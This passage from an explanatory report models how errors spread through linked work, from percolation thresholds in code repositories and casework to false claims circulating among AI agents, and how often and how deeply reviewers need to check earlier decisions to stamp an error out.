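Russo also checked how well 1/κ locates the threshold in artificial networks, running 2,160 simulations on 68 combinations of network type and size. The simulations kept each link with probability q and recorded the sizes of the connected groups. As q rises, the smaller groups grow until the largest one starts to absorb them, so the average size of all groups except the largest peaks at the transition.

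The method recovered the known thresholds of two standard types of random network to within 2 per cent. It overestimated the threshold by 6.4 per cent on a type whose nodes have very uneven numbers of links, missing Russo's target of 5 per cent. In networks that matched the real data on files per change and changes per file, spread took off at a value of q 45 per cent above 1/κ with 1,000 nodes, 21 per cent above with 30,000 and 14 per cent above with 100,000.

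The formula would have given an early warning in all of these networks, but that doesn't prove it is a safe lower limit for real projects. The matched networks ignored time and the boundaries between repositories, so they were far denser than the real ones, averaging 86 links per change at 30,000 nodes instead of 2.6. Russo warns against using the gap as a correction factor.

The model leads to three testable predictions. One is that the real transition in any network close enough to a random one occurs near 1/κ, within a margin that researchers declare before they see the outcomes. A transition well outside that margin would count against the prediction.

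Another proposition is that a repository becomes more fragile as it grows, even if its reviewers work as well as before, because larger repositories keep producing more heavily contended changes, which raise κ. This would follow if the degree distribution fell off as a power of k with an exponent below 3. Russo's estimate of the exponent is 2.12, but the uncertainty range runs from 1.69 to 3.87, so the true value could be on either side of 3. The proposition would be false if κ stayed level as repositories grew.

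The last is that cascades near the threshold should have no typical size. If so, planning for an average incident would badly underestimate the worst one. When researchers rescale the cascade sizes from small and large repositories by powers fixed in advance, they should fall on a single curve. Russo offers this prediction only as a conjecture, because the right powers depend on the type of network and nobody has yet derived them for this one.

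To test any of these against real cascades, researchers would need to estimate q from other data, because they could always choose a q that fitted the cascades. A sharp rise in failures as work increases would not be enough evidence, since overloaded reviewers could produce the same rise without any fault passing between changes.

### Teams, loops and time

The derivation of κ treats every onward link as leading to someone new. This is nearly true in a large random network, where short loops are rare, but people in offices work in teams, which create many short loops. Suppose an office consists of separate teams of ten caseworkers, and everyone in a team reads everyone else's notes. Each caseworker has nine links, so κ is 8, as in the worked example. With a q of 0.15, the formula gives an R of 1.2 and predicts that errors will keep spreading. But an error can reach at most nine other people,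 because no links lead outside the team.

Real teams have some outside contacts, so the effect is usually milder. Gleeson, Melnik and Hackett (2009), in *How clustering affects the bond percolation threshold in complex networks*, compared networks full of triangles with networks that had none. The triangles raised the threshold when the networks matched in every other way, including which kinds of nodes were linked. When only the degrees matched, some of the networks with triangles had lower thresholds than those without. A forecaster therefore can't assume that the formula always overestimates how easily errors spread when people work in teams.

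Melnik, Hackett and colleagues (2010), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Tree-Based Theory for Networks with Clustering*, found that formulas of this kind remain very accurate in several networks with many triangles, provided the average number of steps between two nodes stays close to what it would be in a comparable random network. To check whether loops matter in an office, a forecaster could test this condition by shuffling the links in the drawing, keeping everyone's degree the same, and comparing the distances. An office of close teams with few contacts between teams would probably fail the test, and Russo suspects that many code repositories would too.

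A single κ for a whole network can hide a part where faults keep spreading. In another of Russo's examples, a tenth of the changes form a core in which each is linked at random to three others, and the rest form isolated pairs. The overall κ is 0.5, so the formula gives no threshold. The core alone has a κ of 2, and a fault that starts there can keep spreading once q passes 50 per cent. Adding a link can also raise the calculated threshold, although an extra link can never make a fault travel less far. If four changes are all linked to one another and two more have no links, the calculated threshold is 50 per cent. Linking those two raises it to 58 per cent. A manager whose target was a low κ could therefore meet it by adding links between documents that hardly anyone uses.

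Leaving out dates makes the threshold look lower than it is, because it adds routes no error could take. A threshold can still exist when order matters. *Directed Percolation in Temporal Networks* (2021) uses a simplified, averaged description of the connections to show this for networks in which whatever is spreading can wait only a limited time at each node before moving on. In an office, the waiting time corresponds to how long a faulty document stays in use. To calculate the threshold, a forecaster would have to count only the links an error could follow within that time.

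### Why an office would see a gradual rise

The percolation threshold is exact only in an infinite network. *Critical phenomena in complex networks* (2007), a review of the field, points out that practically all real networks are small by this standard, and that even the World Wide Web shows strong effects of its limited size.

In the worked example, the formula gives an average cascade of 125 documents at 74 per cent AI-assisted review. An office with only 100 linked documents can't have a cascade that large, so its real average must fall below the formula before R reaches 1. Above the threshold, most errors still die out early. In a very large network where links are random, so that documents differ only by chance in how many links they have, 80 per cent AI-assisted review gives an R of 1.04. About 8 per cent of errors then set off a large cascade, and each of those reaches about 8 per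 cent of the network. At 100 per cent AI-assisted review, both figures are about 31 per cent. Even without any limit on size, then, the damage grows from zero at the threshold.

In a small network, the threshold is not visible. Jiang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of 'small' networks*, simulated random networks with ten nodes and measured the share of nodes in the largest connected group. The theory for very large networks predicts that this share stays at zero until the average degree reaches 1, then bends sharply upwards. The simulated average rose smoothly, partly because the largest group in a ten-node network always contains at least a tenth of the nodes. Jiang and colleagues derived a separate method for small random networks, which matched their simulations of 20 nodes much better than the standard theory did. For a single office, a forecaster would do better to use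 a method like theirs, or to simulate the office directly, than to rely on 1/κ.

A network's structure, as well as its size, can make the rise gradual. In *Smeared phase transitions in percolation on real complex networks*, Hébert-Dufresne and Allard (2018) applied three standard methods of locating the threshold to four real networks, including two power grids and the links between Norwegian company boards. The methods often disagreed, and some indicated more than one threshold in the same network, although all three had agreed with the theory on a random network of only 1,000 nodes. They conclude that different parts of a real network can pass their own thresholds one after another. In a ministry, errors might start to circulate within a tightly connected policy unit long before they could spread among regional offices, and no single percentage would describe the whole ministry.

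A gradual rise gives managers more warning than a sudden jump would, if they trace errors to their sources. In the worked example, the average cascade triples as AI-assisted review rises from zero to 50 per cent, which is still well below the threshold. An office that only counted wrong decisions might miss this, because it would not know which ones came from the same mistake.

### From code to casework

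Anyone with a list of documents and the links between them can calculate κ, even if the documents aren't software files. An office's templates and guidance notes work much like heavily shared files. Incorporation also happens in offices, when a caseworker reconciles a new decision with a wrong old one, as the second agent did with the billing period.

Russo's numbers do not carry over to casework. A code repository automatically records which files each change modified, whereas a case log may not show which guidance a caseworker followed. Programmers can also rerun tests after every change, but no test suite can check a judgment about whether a claimant's earnings are irregular. Casework does have its own check, because claimants know the facts and can appeal.

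A bigger difference is that Russo's links join changes that are open at the same time, so the model leaves out faults that a later change inherits from finished code. In casework, errors probably spread mainly through this kind of inheritance, because caseworkers rely on templates, precedents and closed files. A forecaster who used Russo's definition would therefore miss most of the ways an error could spread between cases.

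Many casework errors also cause no further errors. With links running one way, the benefits office had a κ of only about 1, so the wrong rule produced 360 wrong decisions without crossing any threshold. A large number of wrong decisions is therefore no evidence that R has passed 1, which requires wrong decisions to lead to more wrong decisions. When staff reused wording from old decisions, for example, κ rose to about 11, which in a large random network would mean a threshold of about 9 per cent. An AI drafting system that added more such links would lower the threshold further, even if its drafts were as accurate as a caseworker's.

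## Modelling errors that circulate among AI agents and are corrected

In the percolation model, an error has one chance to cross each link, and a unit of work that picks up the error keeps it. This fits a decision letter, which nobody rereads once it has gone out. It fits less well when AI agents work on a task together over several rounds, reading one another's latest messages before they write again. An agent may then accept a false claim it ignored in the previous round, or later drop one it had accepted.

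### Taking up a claim and dropping it

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, follow a single false claim through a group of agents, using two rates. The adoption rate, β, is the chance in each round that one agent holding the claim gets a given reader to accept it. The correction rate, δ, is the chance in each round that an agent holding the claim drops it. If s is the probability that an agent holds the claim now, then one round later:

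new s = (1 − δ)s + (1 − s)f

Here f is the chance that an agent is persuaded by at least one of the agents it reads. If β is 0.4 and an agent reads two others that both hold the claim, the chance that neither persuades it is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so f is 0.64.

When the claim is new, every s is close to zero, and f is roughly β times the sum of the s values of the agents being read. Early growth therefore depends on how fast such sums build up, which is measured by the spectral radius, ρ. Suppose every agent starts with the number 1, and at each step its number is replaced by the sum of the numbers of the agents it reads. The spectral radius is the average factor by which the numbers grow per step in the long run. If five agents all read one another, each number becomes the sum of four others, so ρ is 4. If four agents exchange messages only with a central hub, the numbers grow fourfold every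 two steps, so ρ is 2.

The probabilities therefore change by a factor of about 1 − δ + βρ each round. A new claim spreads if this factor is above 1, which means:

βρ > δ

This condition serves the same purpose as R > 1 in percolation. Unlike κ, ρ counts the link back to the agent an error came from. That link matters in repeated rounds because an agent can pass a claim back to a colleague who had dropped it.

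*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) gives a similar condition for harm spreading between AI agents in finance. Each link between agents has its own strength, which is the expected number of incidents that an incident at one agent directly triggers at the other. The spectral radius of the matrix of these strengths determines the threshold. The model treats shocks that hit every agent at once, such as a compromised software component, separately as a common cause.

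### A chain that should have been safe

Xie and colleagues estimated the two rates for five agents in four arrangements, running 20 trials of five rounds for each arrangement. They gave one agent a random codeword and counted the agents whose output contained it. The spectral radius in the table follows from the links between agents in each arrangement.

| Arrangement | ρ | β | δ | βρ | Agents with the codeword at the end |
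|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub and four others | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 1.34 | 100% |
| Everyone reads everyone | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 1.48 | 98% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92% |
| Chain with random return links | 0 if the draw added none, otherwise 1 to 1.7 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0, or 0.85 to 1.5 | 82% |

The one-way chain contradicts the condition, because the claim should have faded but reached 92 per cent of the agents, more than in the chain with return links. The first agent in the one-way chain reads no other agent, so its number drops to zero after one step, the second agent's after two, and every agent's after five. The spectral radius is therefore zero, so βρ can't exceed δ.

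The mathematics is correct, but it describes the long run, which in a chain starts only after the codeword has reached the last agent. Until then, each agent passes the codeword on with a probability of 92 per cent per round and drops it at a correction rate of only 0.5 per cent per round. The agents would eventually lose the codeword, but at that rate it would take hundreds of rounds.

Multiplying along the chain suits this structure and gives a much better answer. If each agent had one chance to pass the codeword on, the expected number of agents holding it would be 1 + 0.92 + 0.92² + 0.92³ + 0.92⁴ = 4.26, or 85 per cent of the five. Later rounds give the slower agents more chances. The calculation is not an independent test, because the 0.92 comes from the same trials.

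The condition also doesn't account for where an error starts. In another experiment, which used standard software for running groups of agents, Xie and colleagues put an outdated notice about a data source into one agent's instructions. In one hub-shaped system, the notice infected every agent when it started at the hub but only 9.7 per cent when it started at an outer agent, although the spectral radius was the same in both cases.

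The fitted rates don't carry over well to other groups, either. β should be similar in every arrangement if it measures only how readily agents accept a claim, but it ranges from 0.37 to 0.92. The low values of δ are weak evidence about correction, because a meaningless codeword gives an agent nothing to correct. The researchers also counted all five agents as holding the codeword for the rest of the trial once all five had produced it. The fitting procedure starts every agent at the group's average level, which obscures the order in which the codeword moves along a chain.

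### Forecasting one-way work

Much administrative work passes from unit to unit in one direction and never returns to an earlier unit. The benefits office worked this way, so its spectral radius was zero and the condition βρ > δ could not be met. That condition would have given no more warning of the office's 360 wrong decisions than the percolation threshold did. For work like this, a forecaster should estimate how many units an error will reach before the work ends.

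In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) give a method for calculating how agents' errors affect the final output. They treat each action by an agent as a separate node, so even repeated rounds form a one-way network. They then measure how much of an error each agent passes on, multiply these amounts along each path to the final answer and add the results. The number of paths is finite, so the method needs no threshold. They used it to rank different set-ups by how strongly they would respond to errors. Across three language models, the predicted rankings had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.85 with the measured ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. Predictions of the size of the effects were less reliable and were far off in some subjects.

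Yu and colleagues also found that a factual error did far more damage in these workflows when it was in the input that all the agents shared than when it had to spread from one agent. The group's accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average when they gave the error to one agent, and by 16 to 27 points when they put it in the shared input.

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) tested a chain of AI agents that resembles office work. One agent extracts figures from company filings, a second calculates changes and ratios, a third writes a report and a fourth reviews it without seeing the filings. They altered 346 figures after the first step. With no added checks, 60.7 per cent of the wrong figures survived to the final report. When software compared the figures with the correct ones at each of the three handoffs and passed on corrections, 16.2 per cent survived.

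Singh and Pawar predict the share of errors that survives three checks by multiplying the shares that each check misses (24.6, 48.3 and 89.3 per cent). The result, 10.6 per cent, is well below the measured figure. They attribute the gap to reformatted and rounded numbers, but their results also suggest that the checks tend to miss the same errors. Independent checks with these miss rates would together have caught 89 per cent of errors, whereas the actual checks caught 76.9 per cent, barely more than the 75.4 per cent that the first caught alone. A forecaster who multiplies miss rates along a path therefore has to measure how often an error that passed one check also passes the next.

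With a single check after the last agent, 58.4 per cent of the errors remained. Singh and Pawar take this as evidence that early checks matter most, but their final check could only flag errors, while the earlier ones could also correct them. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of being able to correct errors.

### Links that improve answers also spread mistakes

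Cutting links between agents would slow the spread of errors, but agents also use those links to compare answers. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, calculate when a network can have enough links for accuracy without so many that errors multiply.

In one example, 32 agents each form an opinion that is right 65 per cent of the time. Each agent then hears one opinion from every agent it is linked to and adopts the majority view, counting its own. If the opinions are independent, an agent with two links is right 72 per cent of the time. This rises to 88.7 per cent with 15 links and 90.1 per cent with 16, so each agent needs at least 16 links to reach a target of 90 per cent.

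The same links carry false claims. Niu and colleagues assume that an agent holding a false claim exposes each linked agent to it an average of 0.12 times before dropping it. If every agent has the same number of links, the spectral radius equals that number, and the average number of new agents that one agent misleads is:

R = 0.12 × chance that an exposed agent accepts the claim × number of links

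| Chance of accepting the claim | R with 16 links | Most links that keep R below 1 | Numbers of links that meet both needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 0.32 | 31, the maximum | 16 to 31 |
| 1 in 3 | 0.64 | 24 | 16 to 24 |
| 2 in 3 | 1.28 | 12 | None |

Rearranging the links does not help in the last case. Every agent needs at least 16 links to reach the accuracy target, and when links run both ways the spectral radius is at least the average number of links per agent, so it is at least 16. R is therefore at least 1 in every network that meets the target once the chance of accepting a claim reaches about 52 per cent.

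This impossibility depends heavily on the accuracy target. With 12 links, R would be 0.96 and accuracy would be 87 per cent, so an organisation willing to accept accuracy three percentage points lower could have a network in which errors die out. The impossibility depends even more on how independent the agents' opinions are. Agents built on the same model probably share many mistakes, in which case 16 links would not be enough to reach 90 per cent, and it might be impossible with any number of links.

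The calculation also assumes that an extra link adds exposure without reducing it on the other links. If each agent can instead produce only 1.8 exposures in total, each linked agent gets 0.1125 exposures when there are 16 links and 0.06 when there are 30. The total is 1.8 in both cases, so R is 1.8 times the chance of acceptance however dense the network is. Niu and colleagues prove that this also holds for uneven networks, provided every agent sends to at least one other. The result doesn't apply to a one-way chain, because the last agent sends to nobody.

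The amount of damage can vary even when the threshold is fixed. Niu and colleagues ran 21,000 simulations and counted an outbreak whenever at least seven of the 32 agents adopted the claim. With a fixed budget and a two-in-three chance of acceptance, R was 1.2 at every density, but the share of runs with an outbreak varied from 16 to 28 per cent. When each link had its own fixed exposure instead, the share rose from 27 per cent with 16 links to 58 per cent with 30.

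An experienced caseworker has a roughly fixed amount of time for answering colleagues' questions, so time spent with one is unavailable to the others. A template gives every reader the full text, however many readers it has. AI agents that write to a shared file or a group chat are more like the template, so extra readers lower the threshold for their errors to spread, unlike in the caseworker's case.

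### Six copies of one model

Niu and colleagues also ran an experiment with six copies of the language model grok-4.3. They linked each copy to two others in a ring, then to four others, and finally to all five. The 36 tasks were fictional questions with two possible answers. Each copy had a private source that gave the correct answer, with a stated reliability between 74 and 90 per cent. One copy began by sending out the wrong answer, labelled as 80 per cent reliable.

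| Links per agent | Immediate neighbours misled, on average (36 tasks) | Share of exposed neighbours misled | Share of the other five agents ever misled (12 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 33% | 20% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 33% | 33% |
| 5 | 1.67 | 33% | 33% |

More links exposed more agents to the wrong answer, and a third of those exposed adopted it each time. But the design largely fixed this result. In all 420 decisions, the model followed whichever source had the higher stated reliability, so only two of the six agents, those with private sources below 80 per cent, could adopt the wrong answer. The last column stops rising at four links because the wrong answer had by then reached every agent that could adopt it. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment tests whether the model follows instructions and does not estimate how readily agents mislead one another in ordinary work.

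### Evidence that errors fade

In other experiments, errors weaken as agents pass work along. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) cite both kinds of result in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, a study of supervising AI agents. For weakening errors, they cite *Hallucination Cascade*, in which Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had two or three language models answer questions in turn, each seeing the original question and all earlier answers. They ran 500 such chains on ten topics and scored how much of each answer lacked factual support, from 0 to 1. In the three-model chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last.

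Jamshidi and colleagues also matched individual claims from one answer to the next. The next model corrected or weakened the claim in 54.6 per cent of cases, left a false claim unchanged in 21.3 per cent, deleted the claim in 11.4 per cent and made a false claim worse in 7.3 per cent. Some true material also disappeared, and factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769.

The headline fall probably exaggerates the correction. In the main experiment, the overall scores for GPT-5.3 and LLaMA-3-70B match the scores for first and third answers, so it appears that GPT-5.3 always went first and LLaMA-3-70B always went third. The score could therefore have fallen because the final model was better, even if it corrected no errors. In separate runs that changed the order, GPT-5.3 scored between 0.326 and 0.338 when it went last, compared with about 0.418 when it went first. Seeing earlier answers does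 seem to help, but by a little over half the headline fall.

This is compatible with Xie and colleagues' findings because the two experiments measure different things. A model that can see the original question can answer it from scratch, whereas no agent could have checked the codeword. Repeated discussion may matter too. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026), six agents discussed 1,317 questions over five rounds, and false claims multiplied. The estimated reproduction number, the counterpart of R, was 1.08 overall and 1.21 in networks with a few well-connected hubs. Checking claims against outside sources, trusting unreliable agents less and isolating some of them lowered the overall estimate to 0.81.

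In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a single handoff between agents and found that messages often helped when the receiver would otherwise have been wrong. But of 2,667 questions that the receiver could answer correctly alone, it got 297, or 11 per cent, wrong after seeing a message. In 77 of the 82 cases they examined closely, it had copied the sender's particular mistake. The 11 per cent is too low to use as an uptake probability for wrong messages, because the 2,667 questions include many on which the sender was right. Better senders made fewer mistakes, but receivers still copied some of them.

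A model with only an adoption rate and a correction rate cannot represent an agent replacing a correct answer with a new mistake. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore separates three outcomes of a handoff: the receiver repeats an error, corrects it or overrides a correct answer. These outcomes are difficult to count. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes an automated judge that marked agents wrong for reporting their teammates' mistakes, and a judge like that would record corrections as the spread of errors.

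Errors can also cluster within one agent's work. In records of coding agents, Yan and colleagues found that earlier incidents helped predict later ones, although their test sessions contained only 52 incidents. This pattern would appear if errors led to further errors, but also if some tasks were harder than others in ways the records don't show.

### Records that feed later AI systems

A one-way workflow becomes a loop when its outputs are reused as inputs. In the benefits office, copying wording from ten old decisions into the template would raise the spectral radius from zero to about 3.2, the square root of ten, because the numbers would grow tenfold on every two-step trip from template to decisions and back. With an adoption rate of 10 per cent, a wrong rule would keep spreading unless staff corrected about a third of the affected records at every step. Staff rarely reread closed files,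 so the real correction rate could be close to zero.

Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, added AI-written summaries to medical records and had an AI system write an account of the patient's hospital stay. The accounts were modestly but consistently worse than when the added text was copied from earlier notes or came from a template, even at the same length. This is early evidence that AI-written text in records makes later AI output worse, but it does not show that the harm grows each time AI output is added to the record and reused.

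*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes how invented references in research papers can survive in the same way. Once databases index a false reference or later papers repeat it, the reference appears to have a citation history and becomes harder to correct.

Errors also circulate through a slower loop, in which developers train new models on text that older models wrote. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) warns that medical records could gradually lose the variety of real disease this way. Correcting a record would not remove what a model had already learned from it.

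## Deciding how often and how deeply to check earlier work

In the models so far, a reviewer checks only the unit of work that has just arrived. When that work rests on earlier decisions, the reviewer can also check those. An office then has to choose how often new work triggers a check of its sources (the check frequency) and how many steps back each check goes (the check depth). For a simplified model of growing knowledge, mathematicians have proved how much checking is enough to remove an error completely and how much is not enough.

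### A growing tree of decisions

In *Is This Correct?*, Ben-Eliezer, Mikulincer and colleagues (2022) model a body of work that grows one item at a time. They had scientific papers and software libraries in mind, but the items could equally be decisions that follow earlier decisions. Each new item builds on one existing item, so the links form a tree. The chance of choosing an existing item is proportional to one plus the number of unflagged items that already build directly on it, so popular items attract more followers. Each new item has a fixed probability of containing a mistake of its own, and it is also wrong if anything it descends from is wrong.

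Each new item triggers a check with probability p, the check frequency. The checker follows the new item's sources back up to k steps, where k is the check depth, and stops on reaching an item that contains a mistake of its own or that someone has already flagged. The checker passes over an item that correctly follows a wrong source, because that item contains no mistake of its own. On reaching a mistaken or flagged item, the checker flags everything on the path between it and the new item, and nobody builds on flagged items again.

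Suppose decision A in the benefits office rests on a misreading of the law on irregular earnings. Decisions B, C, D and E each follow the one before and apply A's reading correctly. Decision G also follows C. A new decision, F, follows E and triggers a check five steps deep. The checker goes back through E, D, C and B to A, and flags A through F. G stays in use because it was not on the path. But if a later decision follows G and triggers a check, the checker will find the flag on C two steps back.

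With a depth of two, F's checker would see only E and D, which both follow their sources faithfully, and would let F through. Only a new decision that follows A or B directly could expose A. Suppose a new decision follows B and triggers a check, and the checker flags the new decision, B and A. Decisions C, D, E, F and G are still in use. After that, only a new decision that follows C directly can expose C, because any new decision lower down would be more than two steps from the flag on B.

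### How much checking is enough

Ben-Eliezer and colleagues isolate the effect of checking by starting with one wrong item and allowing no new mistakes, so everything derived from that item is also wrong. The error dies out if checkers are certain to flag all of it eventually, and it can survive if there is some chance that part of it stays in use forever.

| Check frequency | Check depth | What happens to the error |
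|---|---|---|
| Any frequency below 1 | 2 | It can survive |
| 1/4 or less | 2 or more, even unlimited | It can survive |
| Between 1/4 and 6/7 | 3 or more | Unresolved in the paper |
| 6/7 or more, but below 1 | 3 or 4 | Unresolved in the paper |
| 6/7 or more | 5 or more | It dies out |

The 6/7 figure comes from a scoring argument. Flagging breaks the tree into groups of unflagged items, each with one item at the top. An item's weight is one plus the number of unflagged items directly below it, and its score is that weight times 2 to the power of its distance from the top. S is a group's total score, and D is its total weight.

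A new item that joins h steps from the top adds 2^h to the score of the item it builds on and brings a score of its own of 2^(h + 1), for a total of 3 × 2^h. Since new items choose heavier items more often, the average addition is 3S/D. A check that reaches beyond the top of the group removes the top item and moves every surviving item at least one step up, which at least halves S. In a group of k or more items, the chance of such a check is at least p(2k − 3)/D. The expected change in the score is therefore less than:

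(S/D) × (3 − p(2k − 3)/2)

The score tends to fall if p(2k − 3) is at least 6. It always changes by at least 1 and can't go below zero, so it must eventually reach zero, when no wrong item is left in use. At a depth of five, p must be at least 6/7. At a depth of four, p would have to be at least 6/5, which is impossible, so the proof doesn't cover that depth. Groups with fewer than k items need a separate calculation, which also gives 6/7, and greater depth doesn't lower that figure. An office that checked 80 per cent of new items might do just as well, since 6/7 is only the lowest rate this proof covers.

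For the survival result, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues count the groups and the items at the ends of branches. An unchecked new item raises this count more than half the time, and a check lowers it by at most two. The expected change is therefore more than 1/2 − 2p, so the count tends to grow if p is 1/4 or less. This bound doesn't depend on the depth of the checks, so even unlimited depth can't make up for checks this rare.

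Checking to depth two fails for the same reason that C was hard to expose. As more items accumulate below C, the next one becomes less likely to follow C directly. By the time one does, the lower items may have grown many branches, each just as hard to expose. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues prove that the expected number of such branches is infinite.

Brandenberger, Marcussen and colleagues (2024), in *Errors are Robustly Tamed in Cumulative Knowledge Processes*, later proved that more frequent or deeper checks never help the error survive in this one-source model. This is not obvious, because flagging an item changes where later items attach. It follows that each checking depth of five or more has a single tipping frequency between 1/4 and 6/7. The paper lists the exact values as an open problem.

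When people keep making new mistakes, the aim is to keep undetected ones rare. Suppose 5 per cent of new items contain a mistake of their own and 90 per cent trigger checks five steps deep. The theorem for this case then guarantees an average of less than one undetected wrong item for every 190 correct ones. Most undetected wrong items would be recent and have few descendants.

Ben-Eliezer and colleagues also give a weaker guarantee for offices that check less often. If p(2k − 3) is at least 12, an error may survive, but no connected group of wrong items is likely to make up a fixed share of the tree as it grows. This guarantee has little practical use. If one item in six triggered a check, the checks would have to go back 38 steps, and the proven limit on a group's size would exceed the size of the whole tree until the tree had more than 10^17 items.

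Much of the difficulty comes from assuming that a checker flags only one path. Brandenberger and colleagues defend this assumption for science, where someone who finds an error in a paper can't contact everybody who relied on it and no central agency does so. An office can do better, as the benefits office did when it reopened all 355 remaining files. In the simple model, if every successful check led to such a recall, even rare checks one step deep would eventually remove the error. A source that stays in use keeps attracting direct followers, and one of them would eventually trigger a check. A complete record of which decisions rest on which may therefore help an office more than deeper checks.

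The assumption that nobody builds on flagged work is too generous to some offices, as the complaint about continuing Carer's Allowance demands suggests.

### Several sources and some hostile work

A real decision may rest on a statute, a guidance note and two precedents. Brandenberger and colleagues let each new item have several sources, chosen under any of many rules, including one that gives every existing item an equal chance. In the version below, a checker decides separately for each source whether to follow it back. The figures come from their formula for a single starting error, with fixed numbers of sources per item and new items again more likely to build on popular ones.

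| Sources per item | Check depth | Share of sources checked that guarantees the error dies out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 86% |
| 2 | 3 | 79% |
| 3 | 3 | 75% |
| 5 | 2 | 80% |

Here a checker who reaches an item also sees whether someone has flagged its source. This saves a step, so these depths are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. The depth of four in the top row corresponds to five in the previous table.

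Extra sources help by giving a checker more routes back to the error, which tends to make the shortest route shorter. They also increase checking, from an average of 0.86 checks per item with one source to up to four with five sources. The calculation leaves out their main drawback: each extra source is another chance to inherit a mistake. This makes no difference when everything in the tree is already wrong, but once correct and incorrect work exist side by side, the proof gives no better guarantee for several sources than for one.

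Brandenberger and colleagues also model a hostile contributor who adds a limited share of the items and chooses what each one builds on and whether it contains a mistake. Suppose 5 per cent of the other items contain new mistakes, checkers follow 95 per cent of sources four steps back, and each hostile item can have up to three sources. The guarantee then holds if at most about 5.7 per cent of items are hostile.

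However, the hostile contributor can't interfere with the checks. Every flag is true, so nobody can discredit correct work by flagging it. The model does allow for laziness, since a skipped check lowers p. In an office, the danger is a reviewer who signs off work without reading it, because this would be recorded as a check, making p look higher than it is. The same minimum rate of checking applies to every structure in the paper, because errors can survive if checks are rarer than new mistakes.

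### Outvoting errors instead of tracing them

An office could instead produce each result several times and take a vote, so nobody has to find where an error began. As Ben-Eliezer and colleagues note, John von Neumann showed in 1956 that duplication can control errors in a computer built from unreliable parts, if the parts do not fail too often.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each step in a process takes three independent inputs and adopts the majority answer. If each input is wrong with probability x, the majority is wrong with probability 3x² − 2x³. The step itself also makes a mistake with probability e, which reverses the result. The output is then wrong with probability:

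new x = e + (1 − 2e)(3x² − 2x³)

These outputs become the inputs to the next round of votes. An error rate of 50 per cent, which is no better than tossing a coin, always stays at 50 per cent. To see whether voting can do better, write x as 1/2 − d, so that d is the advantage over a coin toss. The equation becomes:

new d = (1 − 2e)(3d/2 − 2d³)

When d is small, the d³ term is negligible, and each round multiplies the advantage by 1.5 × (1 − 2e). The advantage can grow only if this factor is above 1, which means that 1 − 2e must be more than 2/3 and e must be less than 1/6. At or above 1/6, every advantage eventually disappears. Below 1/6, the process settles where the new d equals the old one:

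d² = 3/4 − 1/(2(1 − 2e))

| Error rate of each step (e) | Steady error rate of the output |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 15% | 31% |
| 16% | 38% |
| 1/6 (16.7%) or more | 50% |

When e is 5 per cent, voting removes almost all errors from earlier steps, and the output is wrong only slightly more often than a single step. When e is 15 per cent, the output is wrong more than twice as often as a single step, and raising e by less than two more percentage points makes the output worthless.

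Two inputs that come from the same draft can share its mistakes, so keeping inputs independent through four rounds of three-way voting takes 81 separate originals (3 × 3 × 3 × 3). A computer designer can duplicate parts at will, but few offices could decide every claim 81 times.

### Verifiers that may abstain

Majority voting suits a question with a single answer. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) studies tasks that consist of many linked claims, such as the steps of a proof or the parts of a program. Each claim is assigned to one agent, which either reports correctly whether the claim is right or abstains. Verifiers test small groups of claims together, and they also either report correctly or return nothing. Messages can also get lost.

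Suppose a benefits decision rests on four findings, about earnings, hours of care, residence and dates. The agents responsible for earnings and hours confirm that their findings are right, and the other two abstain. One verifier tests whether earnings, hours and residence are all right and reports a failure, so the finding on residence must be wrong. Another tests hours and dates together and reports a pass, so the dates must be right. The agents now know the status of all four findings, although two agents abstained.

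Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik use density evolution, a method from the theory of error-correcting codes, to predict how far such deductions will go in a large network. The method tracks the share of unresolved claims from one round to the next. A ledger with missing figures illustrates the classic version, which their model includes as a special case. Suppose each figure is included in three totals, each total adds up six figures, and the links between figures and totals are random. An office can work out a missing figure from a total if it knows the other five figures in that total.

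Let m be the share of figures missing at the start. Let u be the chance that a figure is still missing after the office has tried two of its totals, leaving out the third because that is the total the figure will next help to complete. The five other figures in a total are all known with probability (1 − u)⁵, so one round later:

new u = m(1 − (1 − u)⁵)²

In a very large ledger with 42 per cent of the figures missing, repeating this step recovers practically all of them. If 43 per cent are missing, the process stops with about 22 per cent of all the figures still unknown. A large loss therefore appears at once, whereas the damage in the percolation model grows from zero at the threshold. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik also show that abstaining agents, failed verifiers and lost messages affect the outcome in different ways, so an office can't combine them into one failure rate.

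The assumption that nobody reports a falsehood is essential, because extra rounds of deduction can spread a mistake. If one of the five known figures is wrong, the office will work out a wrong value for the sixth and use it in two more totals. When figures are only missing, the blanks don't make other entries wrong, so another round can only help. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik state that their theory does not cover confident mistakes or correlated failures.

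They also define a claim as right if it meets the standard the system applies. By that definition, the supervisor who checked benefits decisions against the faulty template never certified a wrong claim.

### AI review that is frequent but shallow

AI could make it easier to check often. Suppose the benefits office installs an AI reviewer that reads every new decision, the decision it follows and the one before that. This is a check frequency of 100 per cent and a depth of two. The theorem about shallow checks covers only frequencies below 100 per cent, so the office might appear safe.

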